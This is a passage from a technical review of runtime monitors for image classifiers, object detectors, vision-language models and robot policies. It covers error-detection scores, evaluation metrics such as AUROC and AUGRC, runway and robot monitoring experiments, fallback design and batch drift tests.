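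Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues (2024), in *DECIDER*, use CLIP to check a separate classifier. They use a language model, GPT-3, to list visible attributes of each class, such as whiskers and pointy ears for a cat. They then train a second network to map early features from the classifier into CLIP's space, where the predicted class is the one whose attributes match best. This is meant to produce a version of the classifier that relies less on irrelevant cues, such as a person's gender when the task is to identify hair colour. The method flags a likely failure when the two versions' class probabilities differ by more than a threshold, which is set using labelled images.

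In its developers' tests, DECIDER caught more errors than softmax, energy and ensemble disagreement. The tests covered misleading cues, rare classes, corrupted images and changes of style. On one dataset, DECIDER still caught more errors after the developers gave each class five attributes of the other class, or removed five correct ones. Detection was poor when they replaced the second network with CLIP itself, because CLIP's features differ so much from the classifier's that disagreement between them is a weak indicator of where the classifier fails.

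*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) uses CLIP itself as the classifier. Its method, ORCA, compares the image with a fixed number $K$ of concepts for each class, such as "humps on back" for a camel, and finds the $K$ concepts that match best across all classes. If $K$ is 10 and eight of the top ten concepts belong to "camel", ORCA predicts "camel" with a confidence of 0.8. Confidence is low when the top concepts come from a mixture of classes. A second version gives more weight to higher-ranked concepts.

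On ImageNet, with the threshold set to accept 95% of correct predictions, CLIP's ordinary softmax score also accepted 72.9% of the errors, while ORCA still accepted 69.2%. Part of this improvement comes from using concepts rather than from counting them, since averaging each class's concept similarities and applying softmax already lowered the figure to 71.3%. The list of matching concepts may also help a person see why a prediction is doubtful.

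### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

Suppose a classifier labels eight images, listed below in order of confidence. The last two columns show the selective risk and the residual hazard if the system accepts every prediction down to that row.

| Score | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk | Residual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 12.5% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.97 | right | 25% | 0% | 0 |
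| 0.94 | right | 37.5% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.90 | wrong | 50% | 25% | 0.125 |
| 0.82 | right | 62.5% | 20% | 0.125 |
| 0.74 | right | 75% | 16.7% | 0.125 |
| 0.63 | right | 87.5% | 14.3% | 0.125 |
| 0.51 | wrong | 100% | 25% | 0.25 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For example, six right and two wrong predictions make 12 pairs of one right and one wrong. If three right predictions score above the first wrong one and all six score above the second, the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

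The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) defines the area under this curve (AURC) as the average selective risk over all possible cut-offs. A lower AURC is better, and in the example it is 12.6%.

A second classifier gets only four of the eight images right but scores all four higher than any of its errors. Its AUROC is therefore 1, the maximum, but it makes twice as many errors as the first classifier and has a worse AURC, 18.3%. Its risk is lower than the first classifier's only when the system accepts exactly four images. If the system accepts six or more, the first classifier makes fewer errors despite its worse ranking.

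AURC is also flawed, because an error ranked first by confidence raises the selective risk at every coverage. For example, take two classifiers that each make two errors in eight predictions. The first classifier's confidence score ranks its errors first and last, and the second's ranks them fourth and fifth. Both scores have an AUROC of 0.5, but the AURC is 35.5% for the first and 19.0% for the second.

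Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, therefore use the share of all images that are both wrong and accepted, which is the residual hazard. They call the area under its curve AUGRC and show that it depends only on the accuracy $a$ and the AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The first term measures the harm from poor ranking. The second remains even when the ranking is perfect, and is larger for less accurate classifiers because they make more errors that could be accepted. For the classifier in the table, the result is 0.047 + 0.031 = 0.078. For the one with four errors and a perfect ranking, it is 0 + 0.125 = 0.125. The two scores with the same AUROC and accuracy both give 0.125.

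The choice of measure changes which methods appear best. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets by AURC and by AUGRC, and the two measures gave a different top three on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, the most confident errors were mostly on ambiguous or mislabelled pictures. A few labelling mistakes can therefore decide a comparison by AURC.

### Two benchmarks from 2022

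Separate groups of researchers used to test error detection, OOD detection and uncertainty estimates, each with its own measures. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) tested methods from all of these groups together. The test used a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer on six image collections, including wildlife photographs, tissue slides and house numbers. The test images included ordinary images, corrupted images, unseen varieties of known classes and images of new classes.

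The results for the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100 show the pattern. The figures are AURC, written as an average error rate:

| Test images | Highest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
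| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Softmax scores, whether from a single pass or averaged over 50 dropout passes, were the best or close to the best on every test in the benchmark except those with new classes. Averaging was often slightly better than a single pass. The ConfidNet paper had reported a higher AUROC for its method than for the averaged score on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But training with dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and the averaged score had a better AURC than ConfidNet. On the wildlife photographs, ConfidNet's AURC was 14.3%, worse than the 6.2% for plain softmax.

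Rounding also made softmax look worse than it was in some earlier comparisons. When a network is very confident, its highest probability can be so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, and those predictions can no longer be ranked against each other. For the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, switching from the usual 32-bit numbers to 64-bit raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95. Dividing the raw scores by a constant before softmax also reduces this rounding problem.

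Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine scores on six medical datasets, including microscope images of kidney cells, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. All the networks had the same design and dropout during training, so a difference in results was less likely to come from a better classifier. None of the other scores consistently beat softmax. Ensembles made more accurate predictions but were not consistently better at ranking the errors that remained. TrustScore did badly on the kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the network's features separated the classes less clearly.

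An AUROC above 0.75 was possible on every dataset, so the scores were useful. But at a threshold that rejected 20% of correct predictions, a high share of errors went undetected on most datasets. Neither benchmark showed that softmax is a good monitor in absolute terms, and neither covers later methods or networks. Jaeger and colleagues also relied on AURC, which three of the four later criticised together with Traub.

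### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests mostly confirm that softmax works well on ordinary images. Kalita and Singh ran 201 evaluations on small photographs, outdoor scenes and retinal scans. For convolutional networks with a newly trained last layer, the average AUROC was 0.876 for softmax, 0.784 for energy and 0.819 for their own score, which is based on small changes to the image. Their score took 8 to 15 times as much computing time.

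The reason is that a label changes only if the runner-up class overtakes the winner. Let $\gamma$ be the winner's lead in raw score and $\Delta$ the list of changes in all the raw scores when the image changes. Kalita and Singh prove that a changed label requires

$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

The classifier's normal output already includes the lead, so repeating the prediction on altered images adds information only if, among images with the same lead, the raw scores change more for wrong predictions than for right ones. Within groups of images with similar leads, the size of the change predicted errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515.

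Averages over several predictions did slightly better. Ensembles of five last layers raised the AUROC only from 0.851 to 0.854, though copies of a whole network would differ more. For networks fully trained on CIFAR-10, averaging the probabilities over flipped and shifted copies of each image raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939.

The small changes were more useful when something had distorted the network's confidence. They helped on images with added noise, and separated deliberately altered images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Softmax scored 0.37, worse than chance, because the alterations raised the network's confidence. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but far fewer attacks then changed the label.

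Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared 20 scores on ImageNet classifiers facing corrupted images, drawings and unusually difficult photographs. These are the average AUROCs for three of their networks:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
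| Distance to nearest training images | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

The Mahalanobis distance detected wrong predictions fairly well on one network but worse than chance on another. A score that worked well on one network could therefore be worse than having no monitor on a different one.

CANARY is Shin and Kim's own method. It starts from the observation that the classifier's last layer already uses the features that separate the classes, so a distance based on those features mostly repeats what softmax measures. CANARY removes the 512 directions in which the training features vary most. In what remains, it measures the distance to the hundredth-nearest training image among those that the classifier correctly assigned to the predicted class. It then converts this distance and the softmax score into percentiles, $s_r$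 and $s_m$, by comparing them with the values for correctly labelled validation images, and combines the two:

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

The weight $w$, set using ordinary labelled images, was between 0.70 and 0.95, so softmax still dominates. Across five networks, each tested on 77 kinds of changed image, CANARY matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 cases on a version of AURC adjusted for accuracy, and the three losses were negligible.

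The improvement is reliable but small. AUGRC fell from 0.1553 to 0.1533 on EfficientNet-B4, the weakest of the three networks at ranking its own errors. Averaged over all thresholds, that is two fewer undetected errors per thousand images, compared with 0.2 fewer on ViT-B/16. CANARY also cannot detect an error when the image looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

Softmax scores are less reliable for detecting CLIP's errors on the kinds of images it classifies poorly. *ViLU* (2025) reports results on 13 datasets, including EuroSAT, a set of satellite images that CLIP classified correctly only 35.8% of the time. On EuroSAT, a softmax-based score reached an AUROC of 0.64, and a method that estimates the uncertainty of CLIP's features reached 0.74. ViLU trains a second model on examples of CLIP's right and wrong answers. This method detected errors better but requires labelled images.

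A trained detector can also distinguish between kinds of failure. The detector in *FailSAE* (2026) uses CLIP's internal features to sort each prediction into one of four groups: correct, wrong on a familiar kind of image, wrong because the image is unfamiliar, or wrong because of a deliberate attack. This could help an operator choose a response. For example, they might get a second opinion after an error on a familiar kind of image, or run a security check after an attack.

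### Vision-language models that can decline to answer

Many current vision-language models produce text, so they can decline a question in words. Tests of this ability use questions that cannot be answered from the picture. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) uses several sets of such questions, including UNK-VQA, which has 9,832 questions, and TUBench, which includes 974 geometry problems and 400 problems based on tables.

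It can be hard to tell whether a model declined to answer. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which asks physics questions about videos, uses a second model to judge this. A response such as "I'm not sure, but it appears to go left" counts as an answer because it commits to a direction. "Neither" counts as abstention if the question offered two choices. Counting every expression of doubt as abstention would make the same model look more cautious.

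*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (May 2026) tested models on spatial questions, some of them about objects hidden from view. It measured precision, the share of abstentions that were on unanswerable questions, and recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. No model exceeded 55% on both. A model scoring 55% on both would decline 55 of 100 unanswerable questions, along with 45 answerable ones. Newer models may do better.

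An alternative is to ask the model for a confidence score and reject answers below a threshold. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) found that this controls the error rate reasonably well on familiar kinds of video. But when the researchers degraded the video evidence, the model's confidence fell too little, so a threshold that is safe for clear videos would accept too many answers about degraded ones.

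Both *TRAPSBench* and *From Knowing to Abstaining* argue that models' internal activity contains information about whether a question can be answered, even when their replies do not reflect it. *Dr. No* (2026) tries to use this information by adjusting internal features while the model runs. LLaVA 1.6, an open model from 2024, rarely abstained on UNK-VQA without the adjustment. The adjustment made it abstain much more often on unanswerable questions, but it also answered fewer of the answerable ones. This trade-off was better than that of rejection based on uncertainty. The improvement was largest when the question did not fit the image or the offered answers did not fit the question.

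These tests cover only part of error detection. A model could decline every unanswerable question and still give wrong answers to questions that can be answered from the image. Similarly, a model could detect every unfamiliar image and still make errors on familiar ones.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong predictions

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should be judged by the errors it catches, because unfamiliar images and images that a model gets wrong are different sets. They tested this by simulating a perfect OOD detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. The experiment combined two networks with 27 sets of unfamiliar images, which contained new classes, altered photographs or deliberate attacks.

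In tests with new classes, the perfect detector rejected only wrong predictions, but in most of these tests it still missed more than 7% of the model's errors, all on familiar images. In tests with altered photographs and attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

Such a detector helps more when new classes are more common. Suppose 40 of 1,000 images show objects that are not on the model's list, and the model gets 5% of the other 960 wrong. The perfect OOD detector rejects the 40 but accepts the 48 ordinary errors, which are more than half of the 88 errors in total. Its safety gain is 0.04, its availability cost is zero, and its residual hazard is 0.048.

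Testing on unfamiliar images can also lead engineers to choose the wrong monitor. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors at detecting unfamiliar images and at detecting the model's errors. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest box around the features of the training images and rejects anything outside it. It caught the largest share of errors but had no such lead at detecting unfamiliar images. Leaving out the training images that the model mislabelled made a simple version of the boxes tighter and raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms. Dario and colleagues, discussing their runway detector, also describe OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for finding errors.

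Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual methods are unreliable even at detecting unfamiliar images, because a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. They trained one to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required features that separate cats from dogs, and using the Mahalanobis distance to tell the two apart gave an AUROC of only 0.537.

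Even when useful features exist, they are hard to pick out in advance. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images. The best directions for one set of unfamiliar images also made detection worse on others. To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues then trained a linear detector on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the detector fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on the hardest set. They call this remaining error irreducible, although a more flexible detector might reduce it.

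Scores based on uncertainty have a different problem, because an image can be ambiguous without being unfamiliar. A photograph of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a cup, all of which are ImageNet classes. Low confidence in any one label is therefore appropriate, even though the photograph is familiar. Conversely, some unfamiliar images, such as close-ups of striped textures, received the same confidence as ordinary photographs. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

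Li and colleagues also tested common remedies:

| Remedy | What they found |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier to be unsure on a set of unfamiliar images | Detection of most new classes improved, but accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than 10% |
| Add an "anything else" class | With cups and skyscrapers as examples, it worked for bottles and cans but not for hamsters and mice |
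| Measure uncertainty about the model's own weights | This became less useful with more training data, because the data left less doubt about the weights |
| Combine features with softmax | No consistent gain over using either alone |

This criticism is weaker against softmax as an error detector, because uncertainty between two labels is a good reason to expect a mistake, even though it is a poor sign that an image is unfamiliar. If a monitor rejects the desk photograph, the rejection counts as a false alarm in an OOD benchmark but as a success in an error benchmark if the chosen label was wrong. For mild changes, such as images from another hospital, Li and colleagues recommend making the model work on the new images instead of training it to flag them.

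### When detecting unfamiliar images still helps

OOD detection remains useful when no answer from the model could be right. If someone uploads a holiday photograph to a chest X-ray classifier, both "healthy" and "sick" are meaningless, however well the classifier performs on X-rays. The results of Guérin and colleagues support this use, since rejecting an image of a new class never discarded a correct prediction. In the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, new classes were also the case where distances and raw scores could beat softmax.

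An OOD detector also requires no examples of the model's errors, which are scarce for a new or very accurate model. But ordinary errors remain even with a detector, so it can only supplement a score that ranks errors. Some engineers combine several monitors for this reason.

The holiday photograph contains no diagnosis, so rejecting it is enough. But a car that rejects its label for an unknown object in the road still has to decide whether to brake.

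## Experiments with monitors for aircraft and robot vision

An aircraft or robot keeps moving after a monitor rejects an image, so its engineers need to know how many errors the monitor catches, how many correct outputs it discards, how early it gives an alarm and what the system can do next.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues used YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object detector, to detect runways. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, placed the box too inaccurately or added a false box. This happened on 20.2% of the test images.

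Three monitors then worked in series, so an image had to pass all of them. A position check used navigation data rather than the image to compare the aircraft's position and attitude (its tilt and heading) with the limits of a normal approach. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll no more than 10 degrees.

An image-statistics monitor measures brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which is higher when pixel values vary more. It rejects an image if any of the four is more extreme than in almost all training images. Finally, an inner-activity monitor runs after the detector. It is a version of Outside-the-Box with several boxes around the features of correct training detections.

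The last three columns below follow from the published figures:

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Coverage | Errors among accepted | Errors among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 100% | 20.2% | – |
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 79.5% | 19.6% | 22.4% |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 80.9% | 19.9% | 21.5% |
| Inner activity | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 89.4% | 18.1% | 37.7% |
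| Position and inner activity | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 72.3% | 17.6% | 26.7% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 59.2% | 17.7% | 23.8% |

Together, the monitors rejected 41% of all images and caught 48% of the errors. Rejecting the same share of images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. The error rate fell only from 20.2% across all images to 17.7% among those the monitors accepted. The inner-activity monitor was more selective, since 38% of the images it rejected were errors.

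The image-statistics monitor added nothing to the other two monitors on this test. It rejected a further 13.1% of the images, but 17.6% of those were errors, the same share as among all the images the other two had accepted.

The position check's false alarms are easier to justify. Nobody has established that the detector is reliable outside the operational design domain, so rejecting a correct output there is a reasonable precaution. About a fifth of the test images were outside the domain, but the share would probably be much smaller on normal approaches.

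The published figures also suggest a simpler check, which is to reject any output that contains no box. Such an output must be wrong, since the runway is always in view under the stated conditions. The detector found 78.1% of the runways, and 86.9% of its boxes were correct. That is about 78 correct boxes out of 90 for every 100 images, so at least ten images in every 100 had no box. Rejecting these empty outputs would give a safety gain of about 0.10, as much as all three monitors together, without reducing availability. This estimate is rough because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. Finding 78.1% of the runways implies errors on at least 21.9% of the images, but the reported rate is 20.2%.

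### Noise, fog and blur

Dario and colleagues also degraded the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. These are some of the results:

| Degradation | Detector wrong | Image statistics: rejected | Image statistics: residual hazard | Inner activity: rejected | Inner activity: residual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0 | 15.3% | 0.280 |
| Medium Gaussian noise | 60.0% | 100% | 0 | 18.3% | 0.563 |
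| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 0.012 | 17.0% | 0.213 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 0.327 | 17.0% | 0.326 |

Gaussian noise is random variation in pixel values, such as a faulty camera might produce. The image-statistics monitor left no residual hazard under this noise because it rejected practically every image. When the noise was light, the detector was still right on 68% of the images, but the monitor discarded all of those outputs. Rejecting nearly everything may be the right response to a broken sensor, and Dario and colleagues consider it acceptable because such degradation is rare.

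Frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the image-statistics monitor rejected about as many images as before. The blur probably changed the four statistics too little to trigger more rejections.

The inner-activity monitor, the most selective on clean images, did worse than random rejection under noise. At the medium noise level, the detector was wrong on 60% of all images but on only 20% of those the monitor rejected, possibly because noise makes the detector miss more runways, and when it draws no box, the monitor has no features to check. Dario and colleagues conclude that all these monitors discard too many correct outputs to be used in safety-critical systems.

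### Checking the output against known geometry

Another approach uses the known shape of the runway. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts where known points, such as the runway's corners, are in the image and how uncertain each prediction is. The system then finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit these predictions and calculates where the points should appear from that position and attitude. If the predicted and calculated locations differ too much for the stated uncertainties, it rejects the output. Satellite navigation receivers use the same principle to detect a faulty satellite signal.

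This check can catch a corner that the model has confidently misplaced, but it has little redundant information. Four corners give eight image coordinates, and the aircraft's position and attitude have six unknowns, which leaves only two independent constraints for checking whether the corners are consistent. If all four corners shift together as they would for an aircraft slightly further left, they still fit a real runway and the check accepts them.

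### Object detectors that predict their own performance

A monitor that checks boxes one by one cannot detect a missing box. In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (2021), Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub described a monitor that assesses detection across the whole image instead. They ran a detector of people and cars on labelled driving images and computed each frame's mean average precision, a score that falls when the detector misses objects, adds false boxes or places boxes badly. They marked the lowest-scoring frames as failures and trained a small network to predict these failures from the detector's internal features.

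With the smaller of two detectors, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.902 on KITTI and 0.820 on BDD, two collections of driving images, when the training and test images came from the same collection. The average confidence of the detector's boxes scored 0.320 and 0.653. One reason may be that a missed object has no box and so does not lower the average.

When Rahman and colleagues trained both the detector and the monitor on BDD and tested them on KITTI, the AUROC was only 0.696. The monitor was thus less reliable in unfamiliar surroundings, where a warning would be most useful. Monitors still commonly use internal features, which *LFA* (2026) describes as more promising than confidence scores. *TRIM* (2026) criticises earlier monitors for treating every frame in isolation.

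### False alarms over time

A camera taking ten images a second produces 36,000 images an hour. If the frames were independent, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about 36 false alarms an hour, with a 45% chance of at least one in any given minute. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a rate below 0.003%.

Real frames are not independent, because each looks much like the one before. False alarms therefore tend to come in runs, so there are fewer separate alarms, but each lasts longer.

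A simple way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several suspect frames in a row. The robot monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only after its score has stayed above the threshold for three frames. If each frame had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, three in a row would start about once in 28,000 hours. But one second of sun glare can affect ten frames in a row, and the rule does not prevent that false alarm. It also delays every correct alarm by two frames, or 0.2 seconds.

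Comparing successive frames can also reveal errors that a single image cannot. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that check for flickering, in which a detected object disappears and reappears within a few frames. Real objects rarely do this, so the detector has probably either missed the object in between or reported something that was never there.

A similar problem arises when engineers set a separate threshold for each stage of a robot's task. If 5% of successful runs exceeded the threshold at each of ten independent stages, about 40% of successful runs would cause at least one false alarm. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, compared such thresholds with ones based on the largest deviation in each successful run. For one robot model, the second method raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on failed and successful runs) from 0.618 to 0.744. But it also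 delayed the average first alarm in failed runs from 15% to 45% of the way through, with missed failures counted as 100%.

### How early the alarm comes

Several monitors published in October 2026 are for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, estimate from such a model's internal activity how much of the task remains. Their monitor gives an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the average successful run. They compared it with two versions of SAFE, a monitor that learns from examples of failed runs. With thresholds that gave false alarms on 5% of successful simulated runs, the monitors had caught these shares of the failures:

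| Monitor | After 25% of the run | After 50% | After 75% | By the end | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% | 60% of the run |
| SAFE without memory | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% | 75% of the run |
| SAFE with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% | 53% of the run |

The version of SAFE without memory caught the most failures overall, but only 8% of failures by the halfway point. If a robot needs half its time to recover, the version with memory is the better choice, although it misses more failures by the end.

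Measures that ignore time can even give a high score to a monitor that only waits. In many robot tests, a successful run ends as soon as the task is done, while a failed one continues to the time limit. A clock that raises an alarm after a fixed time therefore catches mostly failures, without using the camera. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a clock on PushT, a task in which a robot pushes an object into place. The clock had a balanced accuracy of 0.971, against 0.712 for FIPER, a monitor that combines signs of unfamiliar images with uncertainty about the next movement. In a separate test with 816 new runs, changing only the rule for when a run ended raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965.

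Time-weighted accuracy reduces this problem. Let $t_i$ be the time of the first alarm in failed run $i$, $T_i$ the length of that run, $N$ the number of failed runs and $s$ the share of successful runs without an alarm. The version in *ReAP* is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{detected}}\left(1-\frac{t_i}{T_i}\right)+s\right).$$

A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5. So does one that raises no false alarms but detects each failure only at the failure's last moment. If it detected each failure halfway through, it would score 0.75. On a similar measure, the clock scored 0.525 on PushT and FIPER scored 0.554.

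The *ReAP* monitor combines two estimates of risk, one from the current image and one from the predicted results of the robot's next movements. On one robot model, it had a lower balanced accuracy than FIPER, 0.770 against 0.808, but a higher time-weighted accuracy, 0.701 against 0.559. Its alarms came on average slightly before the failure began, while FIPER's came almost half a run later. The failure start times are approximate because another AI model estimated them from the video. At one setting, the monitor caught 62 of 75 failures, but its early alarms came with false alarms on 21 of 75 successful runs.

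### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

An early alarm helps only if some available response can still improve the outcome. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested this by saving the state of a simulated robot at many points in each run, then returning to those points and trying different responses. In 14 of 66 failed runs by one robot model, simply carrying on from at least one of these points had at least an even chance of success. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, in some cases releases what it is holding, and pulls back. In the other 32 runs, neither response had an even chance at any point tested. In some other settings, the script made success less likely.

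They also considered stopping the robot and starting again. This avoids the rest of an attempt that would fail, but a false alarm ends an attempt that would have succeeded. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts would fail, and stopping one of these early saves a fifth of what a false alarm wastes. Catching all ten failures then saves as much as two false alarms waste, so stopping is worthwhile only if the monitor gives false alarms on fewer than 2.2% of the 90 attempts that would succeed.

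In the simulations, even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately was worthwhile only if its false alarm rate was no higher than 2.0 to 3.3%. In all 15 comparisons, the real monitors did no better than never intervening. These results account for time and resets but not damage, so more false alarms would be acceptable if a failure could break something or hurt someone.

### What a fallback needs

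Ferreira and colleagues survey many possible responses to an alarm, with different requirements:

| Fallback | What it requires | When it may not work |
|---|---|---|
| A person takes control | Time to understand the situation | A fast reaction is necessary |
| A simpler controller | A way to operate without the faulty model | The task itself depends on vision |
| An emergency stop | A safe place to stop | The vehicle is on a motorway or in the air |
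| Repairing the image | A known cause, such as haze, noise or damaged pixels | The object is not on the model's list of classes |
| A backup sensor | A fault in the main sensor | The object itself looks unusual |
| A closer look with a sharper sensor | Extra time and energy | The decision cannot wait |
| A coarser label | One action that is safe for everything it covers | The possible classes need different actions |

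All of these take time. The system has to detect the failure, switch to the fallback and complete the new manoeuvre before the danger arrives. An aircraft landing at 70 metres a second is about 80 seconds from the runway at a distance of 3 nautical miles, which is long enough for a pilot to take over or abandon the landing. At 0.08 nautical miles, the nearest distance in the runway experiment, it is about two seconds away.

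The fallback must also be safe enough for how often the system uses it. Suppose the fallback fails in a share $r$ of the cases in which it takes over, and that these failures are as serious as the detector's own. With all three runway monitors, the total failure rate is

$$0.105 + 0.408\,r.$$

If $r$ is 10%, the total failure rate is 14.6%, compared with 20.2% without monitors. If $r$ is above 23.8%, the system is safer without the monitors. With the inner-activity monitor alone, the failure rate is $0.162 + 0.106\,r$. This is worse than with the combined monitors at $r = 10\%$ but slightly better at 20%, because the inner-activity monitor uses the fallback much less often. Under medium noise, when the image-statistics monitor rejects every image, the failure rate is $r$.

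Tests on recorded images cannot show the full effect of a fallback, because a fallback changes what the system does and therefore what its camera records next. Ferreira and colleagues cite a comparison by Haq and colleagues in which simulations revealed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed. Ferreira and colleagues also describe a simulation of a taxiing aircraft in which four monitors, combined with emergency braking, kept the aircraft on the runway every time the neural network would have steered it off.

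*RoboMonitor* (2026) tests a real reel-packing robot with a recovery procedure prepared in advance. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of those 15. The robot completed 35 of 40 trials, and no false alarm triggered a recovery. By the calculation used earlier for error rates, zero in 40 trials is compatible with a false alarm in up to 7% of trials, at 95% confidence. A 7% rate would be too high under the costs in *RESCUE*, but may be acceptable if the recovery is quick and the robot can then continue its task.

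## Tests of noticing a drop in accuracy without labels

A monitor that checks one image at a time can miss a change that affects every image slightly. For example, a new X-ray scanner might lower a model's accuracy from 95% to 85% while each image still looks normal and most scores stay high. Some methods look for such a change by testing whether a batch of recent images or scores differs from a reference batch. Others try to estimate the new accuracy directly.

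### Comparing batches of scores

Statistical tests can check whether two sets of measurements plausibly come from the same source, but they work poorly on raw images, which have thousands of pixels. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of reducing each image to fewer numbers before testing. Using the outputs of an already trained classifier worked best across the changes it tested.

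The test that Sun and Lampert (2019), in *KS(conf)*, proposed needs only one number per image, the classifier's confidence score. It has two stages:

1. While a person confirms that conditions are normal, the system records the scores of a set of reference images. From then on, it converts each new score to its position among the recorded ones. A score higher than 30% of them becomes 0.3.
2. During use, the system collects a batch of $m$ images, converts their scores and sorts them as $u_1 \leq \dots \leq u_m$. If nothing has changed, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test measures the largest gap between the batch and an even spread:

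$$\text{KS} = \max_k\,\max\left(u_k-\frac{k-1}{m},\ \frac{k}{m}-u_k\right)$$

The system raises an alarm if the gap is above a threshold of about

$$\theta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate that the user accepts for each batch.

Suppose five converted scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60. Four of the five (80%) are no higher than 0.35, whereas an even spread would put 35% there, so the gap is 0.45. With $\alpha$ at 1%, the exact threshold for five images is 0.67, so the test raises no alarm. For 100 images the threshold is 0.16, and the same gap would raise an alarm.

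Sun and Lampert tested five ImageNet classifiers on animals that were not among the training classes, on video frames, and on a single image repeated as if the camera had frozen. With batches of 1,000 and a false alarm rate of 1%, KS(conf) detected all of these changes. A simpler test, which raises an alarm when the average confidence is too low, completely missed four of the ten animal species, including the bobcat. The networks were more confident about bobcats than about ordinary test images, although they had not been trained on any.

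About 30 images were enough for a frozen camera and 50 to 100 for the video frames, but a mixture of the new animals required 1,000 to 5,000. A clinic that takes 50 images a day would need 20 days to collect 1,000.

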